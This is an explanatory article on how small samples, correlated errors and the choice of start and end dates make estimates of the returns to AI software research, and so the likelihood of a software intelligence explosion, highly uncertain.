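# Small samples and measurement noise in estimates of the returns to AI software research

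## The returns to research effort and how they are estimated

AI systems improve because developers use more computing hardware ("compute") and because researchers find better software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and code that get more out of the same hardware. AI systems now do a growing share of this software research. If they came to do all of it, better software would supply more automated researchers, which would then improve the software further.

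Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on the returns to research effort, written r. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. In the simplest model, progress slows if r is below one and accelerates by itself if r is above one, an outcome forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Researchers estimate r from a short historical record.

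### Measuring software and research

Software quality has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it by the compute it saves. They fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and work out how much compute a developer needed to reach it in different years. Software efficiency, written A, is the factor by which that requirement has fallen since a reference date.

According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If A is set to 1 in 2012, it reaches 44 in 2019, which is about five and a half doublings, or one every 15 to 16 months. Economists often prefer continuous growth rates in log points, where one doubling is 0.69 log points. On that scale, A grew by about 0.54 log points per year. The literature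 calls this growth algorithmic progress. It looks faster for language models, though estimates differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the reduction in compute at about sixfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for recent models.

The other series is research input, written I. Nobody observes research effort directly, so analysts count something that should rise and fall with it: published papers, their authors, laboratory staff, spending, or the compute used in experiments.

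### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. In symbols:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency. On the right, θ is a constant that sets the general pace, and the two exponents are the parameters of interest.

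λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research input rises by one percent. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research staff speeds progress up by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. β (beta) is the percentage fall in the rate of progress when efficiency is already one percent higher and input has not changed. If β is 0.5, a field that has doubled its efficiency and kept the same staff will progress 29% more slowly than before. A positive β expresses the idea that researchers find the easy improvements first.

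So a growing workforce pushes the growth rate up and the accumulating stock of past discoveries pushes it down. Suppose the two balance, with A growing at a constant rate g_A and I at a constant rate g_I. Taking logarithms of the law gives

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

The left-hand side does not change over time, so the right-hand side cannot either. Differentiating with respect to time gives 0 = −βg_A + λg_I, and therefore

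r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The simplest estimates rely on the fact that, on a steady path, the returns to research effort (r) equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows at 0.6 log points a year and input at 0.4, r is 1.5, and each doubling of input goes with 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Forethought defines r using cumulative research, all the work done to date, instead of current yearly effort. The two definitions agree on a steady path because the running total of an exponentially growing series eventually grows at the same rate as the series.

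We have reason to expect fields to drift towards such a path, because under the law the growth rate of A changes at the proportional rate λg_I − βg_A. This rate is negative when efficiency is growing too fast for its research input, which slows growth, and positive when efficiency is growing too slowly, which speeds growth up. But the correction is weak when λ is small or input grows slowly, so a field can spend many years off the path, during which the simple ratio is a poor guide to λ/β.

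### Why the threshold is one

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of compute c. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets research effort equal to compute times efficiency, I = cA. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the law of motion gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

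The sign of the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, r is above one and the growth rate rises. If they are equal, r is exactly one and efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. If λ is smaller, r is below one and the growth rate falls. Progress continues in that case, and it could still be quick for a while, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

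In a toy example from Forethought, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but successive doublings take longer only if the difficulty more than doubles each time the workforce doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

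In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to only eight months, after which the arithmetic implies infinite efficiency. This is not a forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that r must eventually drop below one as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Before then, the acceleration could be large. Using averages of earlier estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else limited it.

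When r is close to 1, the time per doubling changes slowly. With λ equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 8% longer at an r of 0.9 and 6% shorter at 1.1. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the next doubling would take a little over twice as long as the first if r is 0.9, and a little over half as long if r is 1.1. The two cases end up far apart, but somebody watching the first few doublings through noisy data would struggle to tell which one they were in.

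The threshold is also one only if A has the right units. The substitution I = cA assumes that doubling A doubles the automated workforce, which holds when A measures the compute needed to run a system. Much of the available data instead concerns the compute needed to train a system. Getting from a better-trained system to "twice as much research" requires a further assumption, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

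Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that allowing for this could cut the effective returns to a third of r, which would put all their estimates below the threshold. An r above one is therefore not sufficient in richer models. In the model in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI must also take over new kinds of research task fast enough.

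### Three ways to estimate r

The quickest method, the growth-rate ratio, divides the average growth of efficiency by the average growth of research input. Tadepalli, for instance, divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by research staff growth of 0.86 to get 1.07. The method assumes that the field was on or near its steady path over the years in question.

A regression in logarithms drops that assumption and tries to recover λ and β separately. The analyst cuts the record into short intervals, measures the growth rate of A in each, and fits the equation

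ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error

by choosing the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. The estimate of r is the fitted λ divided by the fitted β. This only works if A rose in every interval, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues could not use the method on American productivity data for that reason, because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983.

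The most elaborate approach builds randomness into the law of motion itself, so that the same research effort can produce more progress in one year than in another. An analyst can then compute the probability of the observed series for any values of λ, β and the other constants. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed series most probable. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing the analyst's beliefs about the constants before seeing the data, and uses the same calculation to update it.

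The choice between these methods usually depends on how much data there is. The law of motion has three unknown constants, so estimating them all requires measurements of A at four or more dates, even if the measurements have no noise. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency for the Stockfish chess engine, but only a single average growth rate for computer vision and for several other fields. Maximum likelihood cannot give useful estimates from a single growth rate. A Bayesian analysis still produces an answer, but the answer relies heavily on the prior, and one data point is not enough to check whether the model fits.

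The estimate can depend heavily on the method. On the chess data, the growth-rate ratio gives an r of about 2.4 and maximum likelihood gives 0.83, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The difference is probably due partly to the slow drift towards the steady path. With the fitted λ of 0.39 and research input growing at 23% a year, a departure from the path takes roughly a decade to fade, which is about the length of the whole chess record.

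### Error and uncertainty

Suppose an analyst has five yearly measurements of ln A: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.1. The best-fitting straight line through them rises by 0.53 a year. Each point contains some measurement noise, so if the same true trend were measured again with different noise, the line would be slightly steeper or flatter.

The standard error is the typical size of that variation in the slope, here about 0.055. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true slope in 95% of such reruns. For large samples, the interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, but with five points it extends 3.18 standard errors, because the analyst has to estimate the noise from very little data. The interval here runs from 0.35 to 0.71.

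In a Bayesian analysis, a credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the probability, often 90% or 95%, after the analyst combines the prior with the data. Bias is the difference between the average slope over all the reruns and the true slope. It would arise if, for example, the tests overrated newer systems by a little more each year. Variance is the spread of the slopes around their own average, and equals the square of the standard error. More data of the same kind will normally reduce the variance but may not reduce the bias.

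Suppose research input is known to have grown by exactly 0.5 log points a year. The growth-rate ratio is then 0.53/0.5, or 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.41. Although the five points lie close to their line and the trend looks clear, the interval includes one, so we cannot tell from these data whether r is above or below one.

The published estimates also leave it unclear whether the returns exceed one. The central values that Tadepalli collects, from language models, computer vision, chess and other software, all lie between 0.8 and 4, and most are above one. But most of the ranges around them include one, as do two of the three 90% credible intervals that Chan and colleagues cite for subfields of AI. Efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown enormously in all of these fields, yet the ratio between the two trends is surprisingly uncertain.

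## How long and how precise the efficiency series are

The growth rate of software efficiency is the least certain number in the growth-rate ratio. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and found that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 11% for learning the growth rate of research input. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

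The usable record for language models starts in 2012 and includes few models from before 2017. Researchers compile it from models that other people trained for other purposes, and for each model they need a release date, a measure of performance and an estimate of training compute. Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful for long because newer models soon get nearly every question right.

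### Lines and fitted models

The simpler way to measure an efficiency gain is to take the models that reach a fixed level of performance and plot the natural logarithm of their training compute against their release dates. If the best-fitting line falls by 1.1 a year, efficiency is tripling each year. This method requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models perform close to any one level.

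Fitting a trend to so few points can give absurd results. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency grows fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold a year. Another line fit in the review gives 30,000-fold a year.

The imprecision comes mostly from the short gap between the models' dates. If estimates of training compute are typically wrong by a factor of two, or 0.69 log points, the standard error of a growth rate from two models is 0.69 × √2 divided by the gap in years. That is about 12 log points a year for a one-month gap and 0.24 for a four-year gap. With five models evenly spaced over one year, the 95% interval would run from one-sixteenth of the estimated annual gain to 16 times it. With the same five models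 spread over four years, it would run from half the estimate to twice it. An analyst would need roughly sixteen times as many models to get that precision within a single year.

The choice of performance level matters too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) drew three such lines, which they used only as a check, each for the performance of a different language model. The compute requirement halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's performance, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's, so the growth rate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the benchmark model.

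Their main method fits an equation to models at every level of performance. A simplified version is

score = a + b ln C + ct

where C is training compute and t is the date. One more log point of compute adds b to the score, and one more year of software progress at fixed compute adds c. A year of software progress is therefore worth c/b log points of compute, which is the growth rate of efficiency, g_A.

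This method uses far more data, but newer models tend to have both better software and more compute, and the analyst has to separate the two. If compute grows at g_C a year, the average score rises at a rate s = bg_C + c. Rearranging gives

g_A = s/b − g_C

The overall trend s is usually easy to measure, but b is harder. If efficiency truly grows by 1.1 log points a year, compute grows by 1.5 (about 4.5-fold a year, the figure Tadepalli uses for frontier models), and b is 1, then s is 2.6. An analyst who estimates b 10% too low would put efficiency growth at 1.39, or fourfold a year instead of threefold. An analyst who estimates b 10% too high would put efficiency growth at 0.86. With research staff growing at Tadepalli's 0.86 log points a year, the estimates of r would be 1.6 and 1.0 respectively, compared with a true value of 1.3.

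### The record from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and found enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of a text better, on three standard collections of text. In place of total compute they used its two components, the number of adjustable parameters in the model (N) and the amount of training data (D). With the constants relabelled, their equation is

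L = K₁N^(−p)e^(−ut) + K₂D^(−q)e^(−vt)

where L is the logarithm of perplexity. The exponents p and q give the benefit of larger models and more data, while u and v give the yearly improvement at fixed size. Software progress makes a model behave as if its parameter count were growing at u/p a year and its data at v/q. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the sum, u/p + v/q. The published coefficients give 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or 0.96 log points a year.

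The 95% intervals for u (−0.058 to 0.032) and v (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero. Their errors tend to offset each other, however, so the total is estimated more precisely than either part. The median estimate is that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growth of 0.99 log points a year, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85, or 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

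Ho and colleagues calculated the interval with a procedure called the bootstrap. They drew models at random from their dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had a new dataset of the same size in which some models appeared several times and others not at all. They then refitted the equation and recorded the halving time. They ran the whole procedure 100 times, and the interval contains the middle 95% of the results. With 100 repetitions, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results on that side, so the ends are rough estimates.

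A bootstrap of one equation also leaves out uncertainty about whether that equation is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications and pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit. The median halving time barely changed, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months means a 256-fold efficiency gain each year. When they excluded transformers, the model design that has dominated since its introduction in 2017, 127 models remained. The central estimate was then 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that efficiency was falling, so the 127 models were not enough to establish that there had been any progress.

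### Why 231 models are not 231 observations

Models from one paper often share a design, a training dataset and a testing procedure, so they tend to lie above or below the trend together. Ho and colleagues estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper at about 0.45. With a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size of m models is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so the 14 models that came from one paper carry about as much information as two unrelated models. Treating them as 14 independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

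For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper, which by the same formula count as 1.6 independent models. As a check, they kept all the models, accounted for the correlation in the fit, and resampled papers instead of individual models. This gave a halving time of 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months. So the similarity between models from the same paper does not seem to have distorted the central estimate much.

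Models from different papers can also share errors if they come out at about the same time, because a new convention for processing text, once a whole field adopts it, lowers the perplexity of every later model. In these data, a year of software progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. Cleaning up the test text differently lowered it by about 10% in one case, and switching from whole words to fragments of words lowered it by about 30% in another, as much as three years of progress. Ho and colleagues think such changes are too small from one year to the next to account for the trend. This is reasonable, but the changes still reduce the information each model provides.

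Suppose a series has 20 models a year for 12 years. Each model independently departs from the trend by about one log point, and all the models from a given year share a further departure of about half a log point. An analyst who treats the 240 models as independent gets a standard error of 0.021 on the yearly trend. The correct figure is 0.046, and the effective sample size is 50. Adding models from the same 12 years could not raise the effective sample size above 60, so exceeding that would require data from more years.

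Estimates of software progress are also less precise because newer models tend to use more compute. If the correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute were 0.7, the variance of the estimated date effect would be about twice what it would be if the two were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.96). A sample of 231 models would then give an estimate about as precise as one from 118 models without that correlation.

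### Estimates as of 2026

More recent work has moved the central estimates up without making them more precise. According to Ho's review, a rerun of the 2024 analysis on updated data gives a threefold gain a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, compared with an upper end of 6.3-fold in the original paper. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also estimate a threefold gain in their 2025 study of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

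*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) puts results from many tests on a common scale so that a series can continue after any one test becomes too easy. Its main estimate is sixfold a year, but this depends on the method. Ordinary least squares on the same problem gives 20-fold, with an interval of sevenfold to 40-fold, and a more direct comparison of models gives anything from twofold to 400-fold. Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's analysis, guesses 20-fold. The error bars on the estimates that Ho charts run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. This is 0.1 to 5.7 in log points, a 60-fold range in the growth rate used to estimate r.

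Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% credible interval of twofold to 50-fold. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day. In October 2026, Tadepalli used a lower figure of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. This figure is an average that gives half its weight to the fall in compute needed to run models at a fixed score and half to three studies of training.

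Each value of r in the table is one of these estimates divided by research input growth of 0.86 log points a year. The calculation assumes that this growth rate is exact and the same in every period, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, original | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 1.2 (0.7–2.1) |
| The same, updated data | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | 1.3 (0.5–4.8) |
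| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | 1.3 (0.8–4.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) | 2.1 (0.8–4.5) |
| Scher (MIRI) | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 3.5 (0.8–6.2) |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 2.7 (0.8–4.5) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) | 1.1 (0.5–2.3) |

Every central value of r is above one, but the ranges all include one. Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, large disagreements about the gain lead to somewhat smaller disagreements about r. Ho expects that replacing a threefold yearly gain with a 10-fold one would raise estimates of r several times over, but the change raises the growth-rate ratio by a factor of only 2.1, from 1.3 to 2.7.

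*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity after the first stage of training. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code, which removes most of the inconsistency between evaluations. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Because the change is so abrupt, any estimate based on the series is sensitive to the choice of dates. Loss can also fall because a developer used more compute, so measuring efficiency would require knowing the compute behind each of the 13 models.

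### Errors that do not average out

Random errors, which differ from model to model, tend to cancel as the dataset grows, but shared errors, which push many measurements the same way, do not. Suppose five studies each estimate efficiency growth with a random error of 0.5 log points and a further error of 0.4 common to all five. Their average has a standard error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 if the random errors were the only ones. With a thousand such studies, the standard error would still be about 0.4.

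Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all find rapid progress. Their agreement is evidence, but it is weaker if the studies rely on the same public guesses about training compute. Another of Ho's arguments depends less on precise measurement. The open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test after about the same amount of training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of twofold to fivefold a year. Because the two models are five years apart, a factor-of-two error in compute would not change that estimate much.

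#### Training compute

Public estimates of training compute now appear to have been consistently too high for at least one leading developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Willison (2025) had already posted a correction in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model.

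To see what this does to measured efficiency, suppose the published figure is k times the true compute. A model that seems to have needed k times too much compute seems k times less efficient, so

measured growth of A = true growth of A − growth rate of k

If compute is misstated by the same factor k for every model at every date, for example if it is always overstated threefold, then k's growth rate is zero and the error doesn't affect the trend.

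If k rises over time, measured growth is too low. This is quite plausible, since developers published the details of many older models, while analysts have had to guess at recent ones. If, for illustration, the overstatement grew from nothing to threefold, it would lower measured growth by 0.16 log points a year over seven years, or 0.55 a year over two. A measured rate of 1.1 would then correspond to a true rate of 1.26 or 1.65, and r would be 1.5 or 1.9 instead of 1.3. If k falls, measured growth is too high. This could happen if an analyst corrected the figures for the 2026 Claude models but not the 2024 ones.

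The effect of random errors in compute depends on the method. In a line fit, compute is the variable on the vertical axis, so random errors make the slope less precise without biasing it. In a fitted model, compute is an explanatory variable, so random errors in it pull b towards zero (attenuation). Because g_A = s/b − g_C, a smaller b means faster measured software progress. Suppose models released at the same date typically differ from the average by 2 log points of compute, and that the compute estimates are off by a factor of two. The reliability ratio (κ) is then 4/(4 + 0.48), or about 0.9, and a true growth rate of 1.1 is measured as roughly 1.4. Random errors in compute therefore bias r up in this kind of model, whereas a growing overstatement of compute biases it down.

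#### Data and post-training

Better training data count as software progress under the definition used here, but producing some of those data takes compute that isn't counted. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If distillation and synthetic data become more common, the uncounted compute grows and measured efficiency growth is too high. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, though their stated reason was that such models probably scale differently from the rest. Developers may also train models to do well on the tests themselves, which also inflates measured efficiency growth if the practice increases over time.

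Most of the series also omit some or all of post-training, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a pretrained model to reason, write code and follow instructions. The OpenAI loss series excludes it by design. Kaplan gives this as a drawback of loss as a measure, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports differences in capability that pretraining loss does not reflect. In its figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

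The direction of the error depends on what the analyst counts. Loss doesn't measure the gains from post-training, so estimates based on it understate the rate of software progress when those gains are growing. Ordinary test scores include the gains, but estimates based on them overstate the rate if the compute figures leave out an increasing amount of post-training compute. Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

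#### Differences between laboratories

Most fitted models treat software efficiency as a function of the date alone, which wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on any given day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could heavily bias estimates in either direction. In Ho's account of this objection, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated.

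The bias arises when the quality of a laboratory's software is related to the amount of compute it uses. Suppose a laboratory with 1% more compute than its contemporaries has software that is φ% more efficient. The fit gives compute the credit for both advantages, so it estimates b(1 + φ) instead of b, and

measured g_A = (true g_A + g_C)/(1 + φ) − g_C

With true efficiency growth of 1.1 and compute growth of 1.5, a φ of 0.2 lowers the measured rate to 0.67, which could happen if the richest laboratories also attract the best researchers. A φ of −0.2 raises it to 1.75, which could happen if smaller laboratories learn to economise or copy the methods of larger ones. The implied r would be 0.8 in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

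*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 1.79 log points. If the true rate were one-ninth of that, it would be 0.20 log points, or 22% a year, and r would be about 0.2. Under the same compute growth, an error this large requires a φ of about −0.48, meaning that a laboratory with twice the compute of its contemporaries has software about 28% less efficient. Such a strong pattern may well not hold, but analysts cannot rule it out without knowing how much compute each laboratory used.

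## How the choice of start and end dates changes the answer

Software progress is not perfectly steady, so even an exact efficiency series would give different growth rates over different years. With noisy data the choice of years matters more, and changing a start or end date can move r across the threshold.

### How much the end points count

The average growth rate of efficiency over T years is

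g = (ln A_T − ln A_0)/T

Averaging the yearly growth rates gives the same answer as using only the first and last values of ln A. Each value in between is added as the end of one year and subtracted as the start of the next, so it cancels. Even in a ten-year record, only the first and last values affect the average.

If the last measurement is too high by a factor of two, or 0.69 log points, the estimated annual growth rate is too high by 0.07 over a ten-year window and by 0.23 over a three-year window. With research staff growing at 0.86 log points a year, the error in r is 0.08 for the ten-year window and 0.27 for the three-year window.

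A fitted line uses all the observations, but not equally. If t̄ is the average date, the least-squares slope is

slope = Σ(t_i − t̄) ln A_i / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

Each observation affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the middle of the window. With ten annual observations, the first and last each have nine times as much effect as either of the two in the middle. A factor-of-two error in the last observation changes the slope by 0.038 a year, while the same error in the fifth or sixth changes it by 0.004. If all ten have random errors of the same typical size, the first and last account for 49% of the variance of the slope, and the middle four for 6%.

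Fitting a line is still better than using only the two end points, which would double the effect of an error in the last observation, to 0.077 a year. The advantage mostly disappears in short windows. With four annual observations, the same error changes the fitted slope by 0.21 and the two-point growth rate by 0.23.

A bad end point is also hard to see on a chart, because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With four observations, the end of the line moves 70% of the way to the bad point, so the gap between them is only 30% of the error. With ten observations, the gap is about 65% of the error. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the first and last points are accurate.

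### How analysts come to choose their end points

Analysts usually have a reason for choosing their start and end dates, which makes these errors more of a problem than if they chose the dates at random.

Many series start at a breakthrough, which can bias measured growth in either direction. OpenAI's image-recognition series starts with AlexNet, which Ho and colleagues describe as the state of the art in 2012. If AlexNet's software was twice as efficient as the trend at the time would have predicted, starting there leaves out the jump and lowers measured growth by 0.10 log points a year over seven years. But a breakthrough may also open up easy follow-up improvements, and the first developers to reach a new level of performance may have had little reason to limit their compute use, leaving reductions for others to find. Both would make growth from that date unusually fast.

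Series also tend to end at a new record, because a surprising model prompts people to recalculate the trend, and that model is often the hardest to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. If we treat the Opus 4.5 figure as exact, the annual growth rate between the two models is 3.9 log points at the central estimate, zero at the bottom of the interval and 12 at the top.

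The interval is so wide because the test contains few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could already do most of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours on the same set of tasks are unreliable.

#### Keeping only the record-setters

Analysts who want to follow the frontier often keep only the models that set a record when they were released. Favourable measurement error makes a model more likely to set a record, so the errors in the remaining data no longer average zero.

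Suppose several equally good models come out in one year, each measured with a typical error of a factor of two. The best measured result will overstate the true level by 0.39 log points on average if there are two models, and by 1.07 if there are ten. A constant overstatement would not affect the trend. But if the number of models grows from two to ten during the window, the overstatement grows by 0.68 log points, about as much as a factor-of-two error in the last observation would add. This adds 0.07 a year to the estimated trend over a ten-year window, or 0.23 a year over a three-year one. Growing measurement error has a similar effect, even if the number of models stays the same. A record inflated by luck can also keep later, better models out of the series until one of them beats it.

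In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in its earlier analysis. Eleven of the 14 were record-setters, compared with 17 of the 33. METR left out some models because they had been far from the frontier and others because they were no longer available. It also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. An unmeasured model can't set a record, so METR's testing capacity partly determines which points define the trend.

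A trend line fitted to record-setting models may also switch from one laboratory's models to another's. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), scores on a broad capabilities index began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, after which its models took over the frontier. If that is right, the two laboratories each sped up once, at different times, and the frontier line doesn't match the history of either.

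### METR's doubling times by window

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of dates can matter. They track the length of tasks rather than software efficiency, and they rise when developers use more compute as well as when software improves. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of their growth to software. Still, the series is unusually well documented, and METR has published trends for several start dates.

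| Start of window | Original tasks: doubling time | Log points per year | Revised tasks: doubling time | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.29 | 196 days | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 1.53 | 131 days | 1.93 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 2.32 | 89 days | 2.86 |

All the windows end in late 2025. The revised series uses the old measurements for models from before 2023, which partly explains why the top row does not change. On the revised tasks, starting in 2023 instead of 2019 raises the growth rate by 50%, and starting in 2024 more than doubles it. If efficiency growth were as sensitive to the start date, and research input growth stayed the same, an r of 0.8 over the longest window would become 1.2 over the window starting in 2023.

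*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 2.31 log points a year. This is faster than the 2023 window but slower than the 2024 window on the revised tasks. The report used new, harder tasks, so the lower rate than in the 2024 window does not mean that progress slowed.

Evidence for a real acceleration accumulated gradually. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, compared its main trend with one for 2023 to 2025 on a narrower set of tasks and found growth rates within 11% of each other. METR had also suggested a doubling time of three to five months from 2024, but had only six data points for it, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the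 doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, or 1.37 and 1.88 log points a year. METR later found a rate of 2.86 for 2024 and 2025 together, much higher than either of these.

Part of the later increase came from changed estimates at the ends of the series. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and that of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, although no AI system had improved. These changes add 0.54 log points to the gap between the two models, which were released 2.7 years apart. That is 0.20 a year, compared with a rise of 0.40 in the fitted trend from 2023.

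The time-horizon scale may also make progress look faster in some windows. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost half of the growth in log points from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's of 320 minutes falls in this easier range, so a window that opens in 2023 includes nearly all of the range.

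Errors in the human completion times seem to matter much less than the start date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which could change the trend.

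### Windows for research input

Growth in research input also depends on the dates chosen. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a convenient date from which to count laboratory staff, but it also set off rapid hiring. Tadepalli cites growth since then of 0.85 log points a year in OpenAI's staff and about 0.88 at AI laboratories generally. The same paper puts growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector at about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. These figures cover different groups of people as well as different circumstances, so the choice of dates does not explain all of the gap.

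To isolate the effect of the dates, suppose research input grew by 0.20 log points a year for seven years and then by 0.86 a year for three, averaging 0.40 over the decade. If efficiency grew by a steady 0.92 a year, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 2.3 over the decade but only 1.07 over the last three years.

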